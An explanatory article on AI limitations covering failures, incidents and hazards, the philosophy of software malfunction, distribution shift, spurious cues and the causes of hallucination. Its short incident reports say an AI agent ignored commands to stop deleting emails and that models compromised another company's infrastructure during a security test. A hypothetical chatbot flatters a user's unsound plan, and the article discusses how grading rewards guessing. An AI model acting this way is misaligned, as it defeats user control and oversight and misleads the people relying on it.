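# Limitations of AI Systems: Technical Failure and Unintended Harm in Deployment

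## What it means for an AI system to work, to fail and to cause harm

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems in everyday use go wrong in two ways that people often confuse. They may fail technically, meaning that they do not do what their makers specified, or they may work as specified and still harm people. Either can result from a limitation, which is a lasting boundary on what a system can do reliably and exists whether or not anything has gone wrong.

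Recorded incidents involving real AI systems are mostly more mundane than those in fiction, such as the computer HAL turning on its ship's crew in Arthur C. Clarke's *2001: A Space Odyssey*. *AI Incident Roundup* (Atherton, 2026) lists by title the 148 entries added between May and July 2026 to the AI Incident Database, a public collection of harms and near harms from AI in use. At a college graduation in Arizona, a name-reading system reportedly skipped some graduates and misannounced others. A delivery robot in Chicago reportedly crashed into a bus shelter after failing to detect the glass. The chat platform Discord reportedly banned more than 8,000 users when its automated moderation misjudged harmless images. In South Africa, failures of facial verification reportedly contributed to disruptions in access to social grants.

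Two incidents on the same list do resemble Clarke's fiction, though neither requires a malicious machine. In one, an AI agent (a system that takes actions on a user's behalf) reportedly tried to delete a Meta researcher's emails despite commands to stop. In the other, OpenAI models reportedly compromised the infrastructure of another company, Hugging Face, during a cybersecurity evaluation.

Many other entries concern people who set out to do harm. Atherton groups 27 of the 148 under scams and impersonation and 25 under political influence operations, but warns that the groups partly reflect what the editors chose to research and do not measure how often such incidents happen. Scams fall outside unintended harm, which is harm that was nobody's purpose in building or using the system, whether or not anyone could have foreseen it.

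### Models, systems and training

An AI model is a trained mathematical function that turns inputs into outputs. An AI system is the model together with the software, data, tools, settings and interface through which people use it.

A hypothetical benefits office uses an AI system to help decide which claims for housing support its officers should check before paying. The system's model uses details of a claim, such as income, rent and household size, only to estimate the chance, from 0 to 1, that the claim would lead to an overpayment. The system also includes the program that fetches wage figures from employers' records, the threshold above which a claim is flagged, the screen on which an officer sees the flag, and the rule that holds the payment until the officer has looked. If the office lowers the threshold from 0.7 to 0.5, more people will probably wait for their money, even though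 the model has not changed.

The intergovernmental Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) draws a similar distinction in its work on AI safety. *Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms* (Perset and Aranda, 2024) locates hazards in the design, training and operating context of a system as well as in models. *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents* (Perset, Aranda and Rispal, 2025) sets out the OECD's later template for incident reports. Only three of the template's 29 criteria come under the heading "AI model".

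Nobody writes the model's behaviour out as rules. To train it, the office gathers past claims that officers have already investigated, each with its outcome *y*: 1 if there was an overpayment, 0 if there was not. The model begins with more or less arbitrary values for its parameters, the adjustable numbers inside it, which together go by the letter θ. A training program then runs a batch of claims through the model and compares the scores with the known outcomes. From the comparison it computes a loss, a single number that grows as the scores move away from the truth. For a yes-or-no question the usual loss on one claim is

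−[*y* log *p* + (1 − *y*) log(1 − *p*)],

where *p* is the model's score. If the claim did lead to an overpayment, a score of 0.9 costs about 0.11 and a score of 0.1 costs about 2.30, so confident mistakes are expensive. The program next shifts every parameter a little in the direction that lowers the average loss *L*:

θ ← θ − η∇*L*(θ).

Here ∇*L* is the gradient, which points towards the steepest increase in the loss, and η is a small step size. After many such steps, the scores fit the past claims reasonably well. The office then tests the model on past claims that it kept out of training.

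Developers first train large language models, the kind behind chatbots, to predict the next piece of text across enormous collections of writing. They then train the models further on examples of good answers and on judgements about which of several answers is better. These models are much larger than anything a benefits office would need for scoring claims, but their behaviour also comes from examples and feedback.

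Developers accept this because for many tasks nobody can write the rules. An experienced officer may recognise an odd claim but struggle to list what made it odd. If a conventional program keeps flagging claims with irregular wages, an engineer can look for the line of code responsible, but a trained model has only parameter values that happened to fit the examples. Those examples also depend on whom officers chose to investigate. If they mainly investigated people with irregular wages, most of the overpayments on file will belong to such people, and the model's scores will partly reflect that choice.

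### Faults, errors and failures

We judge whether a system has failed by comparing what it does with its specification, a statement, written or implied, of what it should do and under which conditions. The vocabulary for this comparison comes from dependable computing, a branch of engineering concerned with systems that people can justifiably trust. *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004) briefly mentions the unexpected properties that may emerge when machines outgrow our ability to comprehend them, but deals mostly with more ordinary problems.

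"Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing" defines a system's function as what its makers intend it to do, and its service as its behaviour as users perceive it. A failure occurs when the service deviates from correct service, meaning that it stops implementing the function. An error is a part of the system's internal state that may lead to a failure. A fault is the "adjudged or hypothesized cause" of an error, presumably worded that way because investigators often have to infer the cause afterwards.

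Suppose a programmer at the benefits office updates the code that fetches wages, and the new code treats every wage as weekly. This flaw in the code is the fault, and it stays dormant while all claimants are paid weekly. When someone on a monthly salary applies, the system stores an income more than four times too high, and that stored figure is the error. The system fails when the error reaches the service, which happens when the nightly scoring flags the claim because the recorded income is too high to qualify.

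The chain can break before that point if an employer sends a corrected record that overwrites the false figure in the afternoon, or if the system compares wages with last year's tax return and rejects the mismatch. Avižienis and colleagues note that many errors never affect the service a system delivers, sometimes because designers built in redundancy and sometimes by luck.

A component's failure is a fault in the larger system that contains it, so one failure can lead to another through several layers. For AI, this is where the difference between model and system matters most. Suppose the data are correct and the model still gives a sound claim a score of 0.95. If that score does not meet the office's requirements for the model, the model has failed. The larger system so far has only a fault, and a further check could still stop the flag. Avižienis and colleagues distinguish failures that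 come with a warning signal from those that do not. Without a further check, this mistake will probably go unnoticed, because a bad score looks like any other number between 0 and 1.

People are part of these chains as well. *Dependability and its Threats*, a set of conference slides by Avizienis, Laprie and Randell, attributes roughly 60 per cent of failures in computer systems such as back-end servers to faults in development. In larger controlled systems, such as commercial aircraft and the telephone network, faults in human interaction are the largest cause, at 40 to 50 per cent, though analysts can often trace these back to development too. The figures are more than twenty years old and predate today's AI, so they are useful here mainly as a reminder that design mistakes may lead to operator mistakes.

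Under the 2004 definition, a service fails if it does not comply with its functional specification, or if it complies but the specification did not adequately describe the function. If the office's specification said "treat all wages as weekly", the faulty update would comply with it, but the system would still fail because nobody wanted all wages treated as weekly. People often discover a bad specification only through its consequences, so Avižienis and colleagues accept that failures can be "subjective and disputable" and may take judgement to identify.

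"Technical failure" is a narrower term for an event in which a system does not do what its specification or design called for. It excludes cases where a system faithfully follows a bad specification. The distinction is useful because a programmer can fix a departure from the specification, whereas a bad specification has to go back to whoever decided what the system was for. But the term can be hard to apply, since much of what people expect from a trained model is never written down. Philosophers also disagree about whether software can malfunction at all.

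### Incidents and hazards

A failure need not hurt anybody. Avižienis and colleagues grade the severity of failures separately, by their consequences for the surroundings, and allow the same mode of failure to have several severities. Harm is a setback to a person, a group, property or the environment, such as an injury, a financial loss or a violated right.

The OECD's definitions start from harm. Perset and Aranda define an AI incident as an event, circumstance or series of events in which "the development, use or malfunction of one or more AI systems" leads, directly or indirectly, to harm of at least one of these kinds:

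- injury or harm to people's health, including mental health;
- disruption of critical infrastructure;
- violations of human rights, or breaches of laws that protect fundamental, labour and intellectual property rights;
- harm to property, communities or the environment.

An AI hazard has the same definition except that the event "could plausibly lead to" an incident. Near misses, events that could have caused harm but did not, therefore count as hazards. (Serious incidents have definitions of their own, which matter mostly for legal duties.)

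"Malfunction" is only one route to harm in that wording. Development can cause harm before a system reaches any user; the OECD's example is a company that infringes copyright by training a model on proprietary information. "Use" includes use outside the intended purpose and misuse, whether deliberate or accidental. The 2025 reporting template is more explicit. Perset and colleagues' list of possible links between a system and an incident includes a self-driving car that misinterprets road signals and causes a collision, but also a system that "functions as intended" and violates users' privacy rights under data protection law.

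*Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) also uses an "effects-based" definition of an incident. Defining incidents by their effects lets people report one before anyone knows the cause. On 9 November 2026, the first day of a passenger trial in Toyooka, Japan, an autonomous bus detected a large oncoming vehicle, swerved left and struck a stone wall. Nobody was injured. The city suspended the service and said the cause was unknown, and the AI Incident Database listed the collision within days. The bus may have misjudged the gap, or it may have carried out its avoidance manoeuvre as its engineers specified, on a road too narrow for it. On the OECD's wording, the collision is an incident if it damaged property and otherwise probably a hazard, but neither classification identifies what engineers should fix.

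### Four combinations

Technical failure and harm are therefore separate questions, because an event can involve either without the other. Each combination can be illustrated with an example from the benefits office.

| | Harm | No harm |
|---|---|---|
| Technical failure | After the faulty update, the system treats monthly wages as weekly and flags 300 sound claims. The office holds the payments, and some families miss their rent. | The same update produces the same 300 flags. An officer notices the absurd incomes the next morning and clears the claims before any payment is due. |
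| No technical failure | The system flags claims as specified. Reviews take six weeks, payments stop in the meantime, and claimants with irregular wages, who get the most flags, fall into debt. | The system flags a claim that lists the same rent twice. An officer phones the claimant, corrects the form and pays on time. |

In both cells of the top row, the software has the same fault, makes the same errors and produces the same 300 wrong flags. The families keep their homes in one case because an officer noticed the problem in time. In the OECD's terms, that case is a near miss and therefore a hazard. An office that logged only claimants' complaints would never hear of it, and the faulty code might still be in place the following month.

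Claimants who fall into debt while the system works as specified are the hardest case to classify. A programmer who searched the logs would find no malfunction. Under the 2004 definition, one could still argue that the system failed, because the office's real function was to pay people the right amount on time and the specification said nothing about waiting. The office might answer that the function was to catch overpayments, and that the debts came from having too few officers. Inspecting the software cannot settle the argument, because the two sides disagree about what the system was for. With the narrower term, they can at least agree that there was no technical failure, even if they still disagree about who should have prevented the harm.

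The grid does not record intention. If a manager had set the threshold low to discourage people from claiming, the flags and debts could look the same, but the harm would be intended. A system can also move out of the harmless column without any technical failure. Reviews that take a day in a quiet month may take six weeks after redundancies bring in many new claims, so a system that was harmless in spring could be driving people into debt by autumn with the same model and threshold.

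## When wrong behaviour counts as a malfunction

Floridi, Fresco and Primiero argued in *On malfunctioning software* (2015) that an artefact can malfunction in two ways. It dysfunctions when it does not do what it should. It misfunctions when it has unintended and undesirable effects, even if it does what it should. A camera that takes no pictures dysfunctions. Some Olympus film cameras took good pictures but misfunctioned, because they overheated and could burn the photographer.

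### Dysfunction and misfunction

An object is dysfunctional if it performs its function less reliably or effectively than people can justifiably expect of objects of its type. A cheap dart gun that often misses is not dysfunctional if other guns of the same model miss just as often. One bad result does not prove dysfunction either, since a sound anti-aircraft missile may still miss its target.

An object misfunctions only if its ordinary use produces an avoidable side effect that gives people a reason not to use it. Floridi and colleagues compare a petrol car with a gas oven that scorched kitchen floors because it lacked an adequate heat shield. Other ovens cook without damaging the floor, so this one misfunctioned. Exhaust fumes do not show that a car is misfunctioning, because burning petrol always pollutes. On this definition, a product can begin to misfunction without changing. If clean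 cars become widely available at a similar cost, people may start to regard the same fumes as a misfunction.

Floridi and colleagues treat safety as a constraint on how an object performs its function, not as part of the function itself. Overheating would be a dysfunction if a camera's function were defined as taking pictures without burning anyone, but they argue that such a definition would require an endless list of everything a camera must not do.

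### The argument that software cannot dysfunction

Floridi and colleagues then argue that software cannot dysfunction. They distinguish a type of software, such as one version of a word processor, from its tokens, the copies on people's computers. The argument runs roughly as follows:

1. A token dysfunctions only if it does its job less reliably or effectively than people can justifiably expect of its type.
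2. All copies of a program carry the same instructions, so no copy can do the job worse than another on equally good hardware.
3. If a copy behaves worse because of a scratched disk or an overheated processor, the hardware has malfunctioned and the software has not. If the compiler (the program that translates source code into machine instructions) introduced the mistake, the blame moves to the compiler, which is also software and falls under the same argument.
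4. If every copy behaves badly, no copy falls short of its type. The designers have produced a bad type, like a model of ballpoint pen that writes poorly on most paper.
5. So software does not dysfunction, and what people call a software malfunction is really an error in its design or specification.

The treatment of bad designs is the most debatable part. Suppose a programmer means to write a program that multiplies two numbers, but writes one that adds them. Given 3 and 4, every copy returns 7 instead of 12. Floridi and colleagues would judge each copy by what the code computes, which is addition, and conclude that it works correctly. But if the code sets the standard, no copy could fall short of it. Avižienis and colleagues would say the service failed because of a fault in development.

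Both sides agree that the user got a wrong answer and that the programmer made a mistake, so the dispute is partly about what "malfunction" means. It is also about responsibility, because blaming every software problem on design makes designers accountable for all of them.

Floridi and colleagues treat misfunction slightly differently. In December 2007, an update to the online game *EVE Online* used a file called boot.ini, the same name as a file that Windows needs to start. Several thousand computers would not start afterwards. Floridi and colleagues deny that any single copy of the update misfunctioned, because there was no normal copy to compare it with. They allow that a whole type of software can misfunction in a loose sense, if comparable software does the same job without the side effect. For example, a word processor would misfunction in this sense if it restarted whenever someone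 indented a line in a certain way and a rival product did the same job without restarting. Even then, they attribute the problem to the software's design.

### Complete control and self-containedness

According to de Haas and Houkes (2025) in *Can't Software Malfunction?*, arguments of this kind rest on two assumptions. The first, "complete control", is that software engineers fully determine a machine's behaviour through the software they write. The second, "self-containedness", is that software is a complete unit whose behaviour does not depend on what other people and programs do.

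De Haas and Houkes reject both. Modern software is too complex for any technique to reliably find every fault, so engineers do not have complete control. Many people also help create and run a program, so its performance can vary, often for the worse, without any hardware failure or design error. In *Can't software malfunction?*, a short summary of the work, de Haas (2025) adds that questions about what failed, why, and who could have anticipated it "generally do not have a single, clear answer".

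Buda, Manganini and Primiero (2025), in *A Philosophical Framework for Data-Driven Miscomputations*, largely accept these criticisms, although Primiero helped to make the original argument. But they doubt that the criticisms go far enough. They argue that de Haas and Houkes end up blaming the *EVE Online* incident on the Windows engineers, who should have made the operating system refuse to delete the file, and that this only moves the responsibility from one group of software engineers to another.

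Complete control is even less plausible for a trained model. The developers of the benefits office's model chose the past claims, the loss and the size of the training steps, but nobody decided to give a particular sound claim a score of 0.95. They can retrain the model on different examples to change that score, but this may change many other scores. Manganini points out in *Bias and Miscomputation*, a 2026 doctoral thesis, that designers can encourage or discourage patterns of behaviour by changing a model's structure or training. They cannot allow or forbid a behaviour by writing it into the model's specification.

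Some of the resulting behaviour is very hard to foresee. In one well-known experiment, researchers changed a picture of a panda too slightly for people to notice, and an otherwise accurate model classified it as a gibbon with high confidence. Developers still directly control the rest of the system. For example, the benefits office can require an officer to phone each claimant before stopping a payment, which protects people whatever score the model gives.

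Self-containedness does not fit trained models well either. A chatbot's answer depends on the conversation so far, the deployer's instructions, any documents it retrieves and usually random choices between possible words. Buda and colleagues note that image generators typically produce at least two different pictures for the same request. Two people can therefore get very different service from the same model even though neither has a defective copy.

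The premise that copies of software are identical still holds for a trained model's parameters, but it is less clear what counts as the type. Many different models can fit the same data equally well overall and still contradict each other on individual cases. Suppose the benefits office trains its model twice on the same claims, starting from different random values, and the second model is less reliable than models trained this way usually are. If the type is the training procedure, the second model dysfunctions by Floridi and colleagues' own definition, even though the hardware worked and nobody made a design error. If each set of parameters is its own type, dysfunction remains impossible. The procedure seems the more natural choice because it is what the developers designed.

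### A specification partly made of data

For conventional software, engineers judge a program's correctness against its specification. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Philosophy of Computer Science* quotes the philosopher Raymond Turner, who describes a specification as having "correctness jurisdiction over an artefact". If the program and the specification disagree, engineers normally change the program. They sometimes revise the specification instead, for instance when it misstates what the clients wanted.

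According to Buda and colleagues, a trained model has no functional specification of its own in this sense, because its function emerges from the training examples. Training replaces some of the process in which engineers ask clients what they need. The examples therefore imply part of the specification, but their authority is weak. If the benefits model's output differs from the outcome recorded for an old claim, an officer might conclude that the model is wrong, or that a colleague recorded the wrong outcome years ago. The file also contains no direct answer for kinds of claim that nobody investigated.

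Buda and colleagues illustrate the problem with a system that classifies faces as male or female. Suppose its training photographs show only men with masculine features and women with feminine ones. If the system labels a man with feminine features as a woman, it follows the pattern in its data but is wrong about him. Labelling him correctly would break that pattern, so either result can count as an error, depending on whether we judge it against the data or the facts.

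Some errors are also unavoidable. In a common statistical description, the true outcome *Y* is

*Y* = *F*(*X*) + ε,

where *X* is the information available to the model, *F* is the best rule for predicting the outcome from that information, and ε stands for everything the information leaves out. Training produces only an approximation of *F*, and better data or methods may improve it. But even a model that had learned *F* exactly would make mistakes because of ε. Two claimants might submit identical forms, and only one of them might go on to receive an overpayment. The model must give both the same score, so it cannot be right about both. A realistic specification for such a model therefore sets an acceptable rate of error and does not demand the right answer every time.

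A model can also give right answers for bad reasons. In another experiment that Buda and colleagues discuss, researchers trained a classifier to tell wolves from dogs, using pictures in which the wolves often stood in snow. The classifier learned to rely on the background, which was not what anyone wanted it to learn. It could still perform well on similar pictures, and it would have met a specification that covered only its answers.

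### Three standards of correct behaviour

We have to choose a standard before we can call a behaviour wrong. One standard is the written specification, which is what the developer or deployer has put on record. Another is the developer's intention, which is what the people who built the system wanted it to do, including things they never wrote down. A third is the user's reasonable expectation, which is what someone who uses the system, or is subject to its decisions, can fairly count on, given the kind of system it is and how its provider presents it.

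Manganini gives an example in which all three come apart. Engineers design traffic lights for a crossroads, with a safety condition that we can write as

□(North = red ∨ East = red).

The box means "always" and ∨ means "or", so at least one of the two roads must have a red light at all times. A small hardware fault keeps one light red for a few seconds too long, so both roads briefly have red lights, which still satisfies the safety condition. The designer, who was thinking only of vehicles, regards the delay as a glitch. But pedestrians have started to use the pause to cross, and for them the lights work properly only when the delay occurs.

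Buda and colleagues draw a related distinction for AI. An "implementation miscomputation" departs from the designer's intentions, and an "instruction miscomputation" conflicts with what the user asked for or knows. Between August 2024 and May 2025 they repeatedly asked Microsoft's image generator for "a person holding a knife". In the results they show, the generator drew cartoon characters holding wooden spoons. They suspect that automatic safeguards against violent or racially biased pictures were responsible, because adding "in the kitchen" to the request produced realistic pictures of people with knives. If so, the safeguards served the developer's intention to prevent harmful pictures, but worked against its intention to produce accurate ones and against the user's request.

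User expectations need the word "reasonable", since otherwise any disappointment would count as a malfunction. Floridi and colleagues point out that a telephone that makes a poor doorstop is not a faulty doorstop, because nobody designed or sold it as one. (Product liability law has its own test for whether a product is defective.)

### Three hard cases

Suppose the benefits office adds a chatbot to its website. A claimant asks how long she has to appeal against a decision, and the chatbot answers three months when the limit is one month. Language models sometimes make such errors because of how developers train and test them. If the written specification requires every answer to match the official rules, the wrong answer is a technical failure. If it requires correct answers to 95 per cent of a set of test questions, the chatbot may still have met it. The office intended the chatbot to give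 correct deadlines, but the company that trained the underlying model may have intended only that it produce helpful text.

The claimant can reasonably expect an official website to give the right deadline, though she could not expect the same accuracy from a story she asked the chatbot to invent. A warning that the chatbot makes mistakes might lower that expectation, but only slightly if she can't easily check the answer. The standard can also rise over time, as the standard for exhaust fumes may. Once similar chatbots routinely check deadlines against official rules, people can fairly expect this one to do the same.

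A classifier's mistakes within its stated error rate raise a different difficulty. Suppose the office's specification allows its system to flag at most 5 per cent of sound claims, and the system flags 480 out of 10,000, or 4.8 per cent. Each of the 480 flags is a mistake, but the system has met its specification. As with the missile, one mistake does not show that the system lacks the capacity it should have. The developers would have preferred no mistakes, but they knowingly accepted some, so the result also fits their intention.

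A person whose payment stops may still have a reasonable complaint if nobody corrects the mistake quickly, even though she cannot expect a perfect classifier. The overall error rate may also hide an uneven burden. If 1,000 of the sound claims come from people with irregular wages, and they receive 300 of the 480 wrong flags, their error rate is 30 per cent. For everyone else it is 2 per cent. Even if these figures would dismay the developers, the system still meets its specification unless the specification set a limit for each group. Vehicle safety standards use the term "functional insufficiency" for gaps in a specification or in achievable performance that make a fault-free system unsafe.

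The last case is a model that flatters its user. A man asks a chatbot whether his plan to open a restaurant is sound. The chatbot praises the plan and does not mention that the rent exceeds any plausible income. If the people who compared answers during training tended to prefer praise, the model's behaviour is consistent with its training data. A written instruction to be "supportive" would not clearly rule the answer out, but an instruction to point out serious problems would. The developers probably wanted honest advice, but they may also have wanted people to enjoy the product and come back, and may never have decided which mattered more.

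The man may be delighted with the answer, but he asked whether the plan was sound, so he could reasonably expect to hear about the rent. A developer who relied on satisfaction ratings would probably record this conversation as a success, because the ratings measure whether a user was pleased, not whether he got what he could reasonably expect. The claimant with the wrong deadline will at least discover the mistake when the office rejects her appeal, but if the restaurant fails, its owner may blame the food and never realise that the answer was flawed.

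### Why the standard should be explicit

No standard for what counts as a malfunction works well on its own. If only the written specification counted, a provider could keep wrong behaviour from counting as a malfunction by writing a vague one. Intentions are hard to check after something has gone wrong, and people in the same company may have had different ones. Reasonable expectations protect users better, but people disagree about what is reasonable, and developers cannot test a system against an expectation until someone has stated it.

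Buda and colleagues favour a pragmatic account, in which a system is correct when the requirements of everyone who designs, runs and uses it converge. This account usefully allows for uses that nobody planned. Tatsuo Horiuchi, for example, made pictures with the drawing tools in the spreadsheet program Excel. Excel's designers had not foreseen this use, but that did not make it a malfunction. The account is less helpful when the requirements do not converge and someone has to decide whose should prevail.

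People who report a malfunction should therefore state which standard they mean. The benefits office could report that the chatbot met its 95 per cent accuracy target but gave a wrong deadline that a claimant could reasonably have trusted. A programmer who read only that the chatbot had "malfunctioned" might spend a week looking for a bug. With the fuller description, the office would know to reconsider the target, or to have the chatbot show claimants the official deadline instead of composing its own answer.

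## Limits in what models know and recognise

Language models sometimes state falsehoods as fact, as the benefits office's chatbot did when it told a claimant that she had three months to appeal. The software was working normally, and it had this limitation when the office installed it. Models can also be less accurate for people or situations that were rare in their training data. They may rely on cues that only happened to accompany the right answers, or express more confidence than their accuracy justifies. A model may do very well at one task and badly at another that seems no harder.

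*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2026) summarised the evidence as of February 2026, with contributions from more than 100 experts. It reported that AI systems sometimes fabricated information, wrote flawed code and gave misleading advice, and that existing techniques did not make these failures rare enough for many high-stakes uses. Models released since then make fewer simple mistakes, but they have improved much more on some weaknesses than on others.

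### Distribution shift

Distribution shift is a difference between the data developers use to train or test a model and the data it receives in use. It causes problems because training lowers the average loss over past examples. A type of case that makes up a tenth of those examples has only a tenth of the weight in that average, and a type that is absent has none.

Suppose the benefits office's model is right about 98 per cent of claims from people with regular wages (group A) and 68 per cent of claims from people with irregular wages (group B). The office tests it on a file with nine claims from group A for every one from group B:

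0.9 × 98 + 0.1 × 68 = 95 per cent.

A year later, after a large employer has replaced permanent staff with casual workers, the claims are evenly split:

0.5 × 98 + 0.5 × 68 = 83 per cent.

The office now gets 17 wrong results in every hundred claims, up from 5, although the model's parameters have not changed. The model was just as inaccurate on claims with irregular wages when it was tested, but the average hid this. If the office had recorded the accuracy for each group, it could have calculated the effect of the new mix of claims in advance. Whether the drop counts as a technical failure depends on whether the office specified 95 per cent accuracy for claims like those in the test file or for whatever claims arrive.

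A change in the mix is the mildest form of the problem, because accuracy within each group stays the same. The office might also introduce a new kind of benefit, with forms unlike any in the training data. Or the rules might change, for example if the government raises the income limit. A payment that was too high last year may then be correct this year, but the model will still score claims by the old limit, even if it is trained on more of last year's claims.

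For general-purpose models, the most important shift today is probably between benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions, and ordinary work. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) point out in *We tried to automate Epoch* that benchmarks often contain only tasks that are easy to grade, and that developers sometimes train models specifically to do well on them. Their research group, Epoch AI, also reviews benchmarks. Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that in October 2026 the group judged one new benchmark sound and three flawed, and lacked the information to judge four more.

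Broader training data have probably made distribution shift less severe. A model trained on much of the public internet has been exposed to far more dialects, document formats and unusual jobs than one trained on a single office's files. But no single figure can measure the improvement, because the severity of the shift depends on the gap between particular test data and particular users. Broader data also don't help with facts that change after training, or with rules that exist only inside one organisation.

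### Accidental cues

Training favours any pattern that lowers the loss, even if it has nothing to do with the task. The classifier that recognised wolves by the snow behind them is a simple case. Suppose one branch of the benefits office handled all tip-offs about suspicious claims and stamped its forms in red. Most overpayments on file would then carry a red stamp, and a model that read scanned forms could do well by looking for it. The model would seem accurate until the branch closed or the office moved its forms online.

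The same thing has happened with medical images. In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia in chest radiographs* (2018), Zech and colleagues trained neural networks on X-rays from several American hospitals. About 34 per cent of the X-rays at one hospital showed pneumonia, compared with about 1 per cent at another. A network could therefore do well by identifying which hospital an image came from, and the researchers found that networks could do this almost perfectly.

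Zech and colleagues measured performance as the chance that a random X-ray with pneumonia gets a higher score than a random one without it, so guessing gives 0.5 and perfect sorting gives 1. Ranking the images by hospital alone gave 0.861. A network trained on images from both hospitals reached 0.931 on new images from those hospitals, but only 0.815 on images from a third. The network had learned something about pneumonia, but its results at the first two hospitals overstated how well it could detect the disease.

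An ordinary test on held-out data will not reveal that a model relies on a cue that merely accompanies the right answer, because the held-out data contain the same cue. Developers need test cases in which the cue suggests the wrong answer, such as wolves on grass or stamped forms from honest claimants. To build these cases, they must guess what the cue might be, which is hard when a model was trained on billions of documents.

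Some accidental associations in language models have lasted for years. Gubailovsky (2026), in *ИИ-модели больше не выдумывают ссылки, но льстят всё больше*, reported on two Stanford researchers who collected 50 widely cited quirks of language models from papers dated late 2022 to late 2025. They then gave the original prompts to 20 models released between mid-2024 and late 2026. Nearly half of the quirks had practically disappeared in the newer models, after about 16 months on average. A tendency to reason at length about simple arithmetic lasted only six weeks after researchers described it, but models went on stereotyping Black women as "resilient" for more than three years.

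These results may make the newer models look somewhat better than they are. The researchers reused published prompts, some of them famous, and developers may have trained later models on those examples or on discussions of them. A model could then pass the old test but still show the same weakness on reworded questions.

### Why language models fabricate

Fabrication, often called hallucination, is a false statement that a language model presents as fact. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked a leading model of the time for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. It gave three different dates in three attempts, all wrong. They also asked three popular chatbots for the title of his doctoral dissertation and got three plausible but incorrect titles.

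Kalai and colleagues explain such answers partly by pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to imitate a large body of text. They compare writing true statements with the simpler task of sorting statements into valid ones and errors. A model that writes only valid statements must in effect be able to tell the two apart, so anything that makes the sorting hard also causes errors in the writing.

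To make this precise, let *V* be the set of valid statements and *E* the set of plausible errors, and write |*V*| and |*E*| for their sizes. Any language model gives each statement a probability of being written. We can turn it into a sorter by calling a statement valid if its probability is above 1/|*E*|. We then test the sorter on a mixture that is half valid statements from the training text and half random errors. If it sorts a fraction *m* of them wrongly, the share of errors in the text the model writes is at least

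2*m* − |*V*|/|*E*| − δ.

Here δ is the gap between the total probability the model gives to statements above the threshold and their frequency in the training text. Kalai and colleagues argue that pretraining keeps this gap small.

The bound follows from the two kinds of mistake the sorter can make. If it accepts many false statements, the model gives each of them a probability above 1/|*E*|, and together they make up a sizeable share of what the model writes. If it rejects many true statements, the model gives them very little probability. Most of the remaining probability then goes to errors, because there are far more plausible errors than truths.

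One birthday is enough to check the formula. Of 365 possible dates, one is valid and 364 are errors. A model with no information gives each date a probability of 1/365, which is below the threshold of 1/364, so the sorter rejects every date, including the true one. The sorter is wrong on half of the test mixture, so *m* is one half, and δ is zero because no date is above the threshold. The bound is therefore 1 − 1/364, or about 99.7 per cent. A model that guesses evenly among the dates is wrong 364 times in 365, also about 99.7 per cent.

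Models have difficulty with arbitrary facts that appear rarely in the training text. Most facts are easier because they appear many times or follow a pattern, as spelling does. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2023) links the rate of fabrication to the share of arbitrary facts that appear exactly once in the training text. If 20 per cent of birthday facts appear once, we should expect a model that has only been pretrained to be wrong about at least 20 per cent of birthdays.

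The link comes from an old statistical estimate. If 20 of a birdwatcher's 100 sightings are of species seen only once, the chance that the next sighting will be of a new species is roughly 20 per cent. Likewise, if many facts appear only once in the text, there are probably many others that it never mentions.

### How grading rewards guessing

The argument above does not explain why fabrication persists in finished products, because developers train models further after pretraining, often to reduce fabrication. Kalai and colleagues blame the benchmarks developers use to judge their models, most of which give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with a 10 per cent chance of being right therefore earns 0.1 points on average, so a model that always guesses will outscore an otherwise identical model that admits when it is unsure. Developers who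 choose models by their scores will tend to choose the one that guesses.

Kalai and colleagues suggest changing the marking of the main benchmarks. One way is to state a confidence level *t* in the question and deduct *t*/(1 − *t*) points for a wrong answer. If *c* is the chance that the answer is right, answering earns on average

*c* − (1 − *c*) × *t*/(1 − *t*),

which is above zero only when *c* is greater than *t*. With *t* at 0.9, a wrong answer costs nine points. An answer with a 60 per cent chance of being right would then lose three points on average, so the better choice is to say "I don't know". With a 95 per cent chance it would gain half a point.

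### Objections to the argument

*Innovation* (2026) notes that Kalai and Vempala's earlier framework counts a statement as true only if it belongs to the source from which the training text comes. A model trained on Wikipedia would therefore count as hallucinating whenever it wrote something absent from Wikipedia, even if the statement was correct. The 2025 argument separates valid statements from errors directly, but it assumes that the training text contains no errors. Kalai and colleagues reply that the errors in real text should only lead models to make more of them.

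Language models do not inevitably fabricate. The bound applies to models that imitate the whole range of their training text, and Kalai and colleagues point out that a model that always answered "I don't know" would make no errors. Such a model would be useless, so the practical question is how many right answers a developer must give up to avoid the wrong ones.

Wei Xing, a mathematician at the University of Sheffield, objected in *The Conversation* in September 2025 that the proposed remedy might be commercially unattractive. Xing argued that if a chatbot declined to answer even 30 per cent of questions, many of its users would leave for one that sounded more certain. If Xing is right, customers reward guessing as well as tests do, and new marking rules would remove only part of the incentive. The objection seems weaker for professional uses, where a deployer may lose more from one false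 answer than from several unanswered questions.

Kalai and colleagues also argued that only changing the main benchmarks would solve the problem, and that adding specialised hallucination tests would not be enough. Models have since come to fabricate far less often. Developers may have reduced fabrication partly by penalising wrong answers in their own training, which would support the paper's diagnosis even if public benchmarks mattered less than it suggested.

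### Current fabrication rates

One of the lowest recent hallucination rates comes from AA-Omniscience, a test of factual knowledge run by the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis. *Gemini 4 Carbon Hits 4.2% Hallucination Rate* (Voss, 2026) reports that this Google model, then unreleased, had the lowest rate among models that answered at least 45 per cent of the questions correctly. The 45 per cent threshold matters because a model can avoid fabricating by refusing to answer. At a rate of 4.2 per cent, a model that answered 45 of 100 questions correctly would give about four false answers if the rate covers all questions, or about two if it covers only those the model did not get right. In either case, it would decline to answer about half the questions.

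Error rates are much higher under other conditions. Blake (2026) reports in *Enterprise AI Hallucinations Now Have Layered Controls* that OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Terra reduced factual errors on the company's internal tests from 53.6 to 16.7 per cent. The lower figure, still about one response in six, applies when the model runs at low reasoning effort, which saves time and money. Blake also cites a study by the marketing firm First Page Sage in which web search combined with longer reasoning lowered the rate to 8.6 per cent, and instructing models to flag uncertainty cut fabrications by 26.9 per cent.

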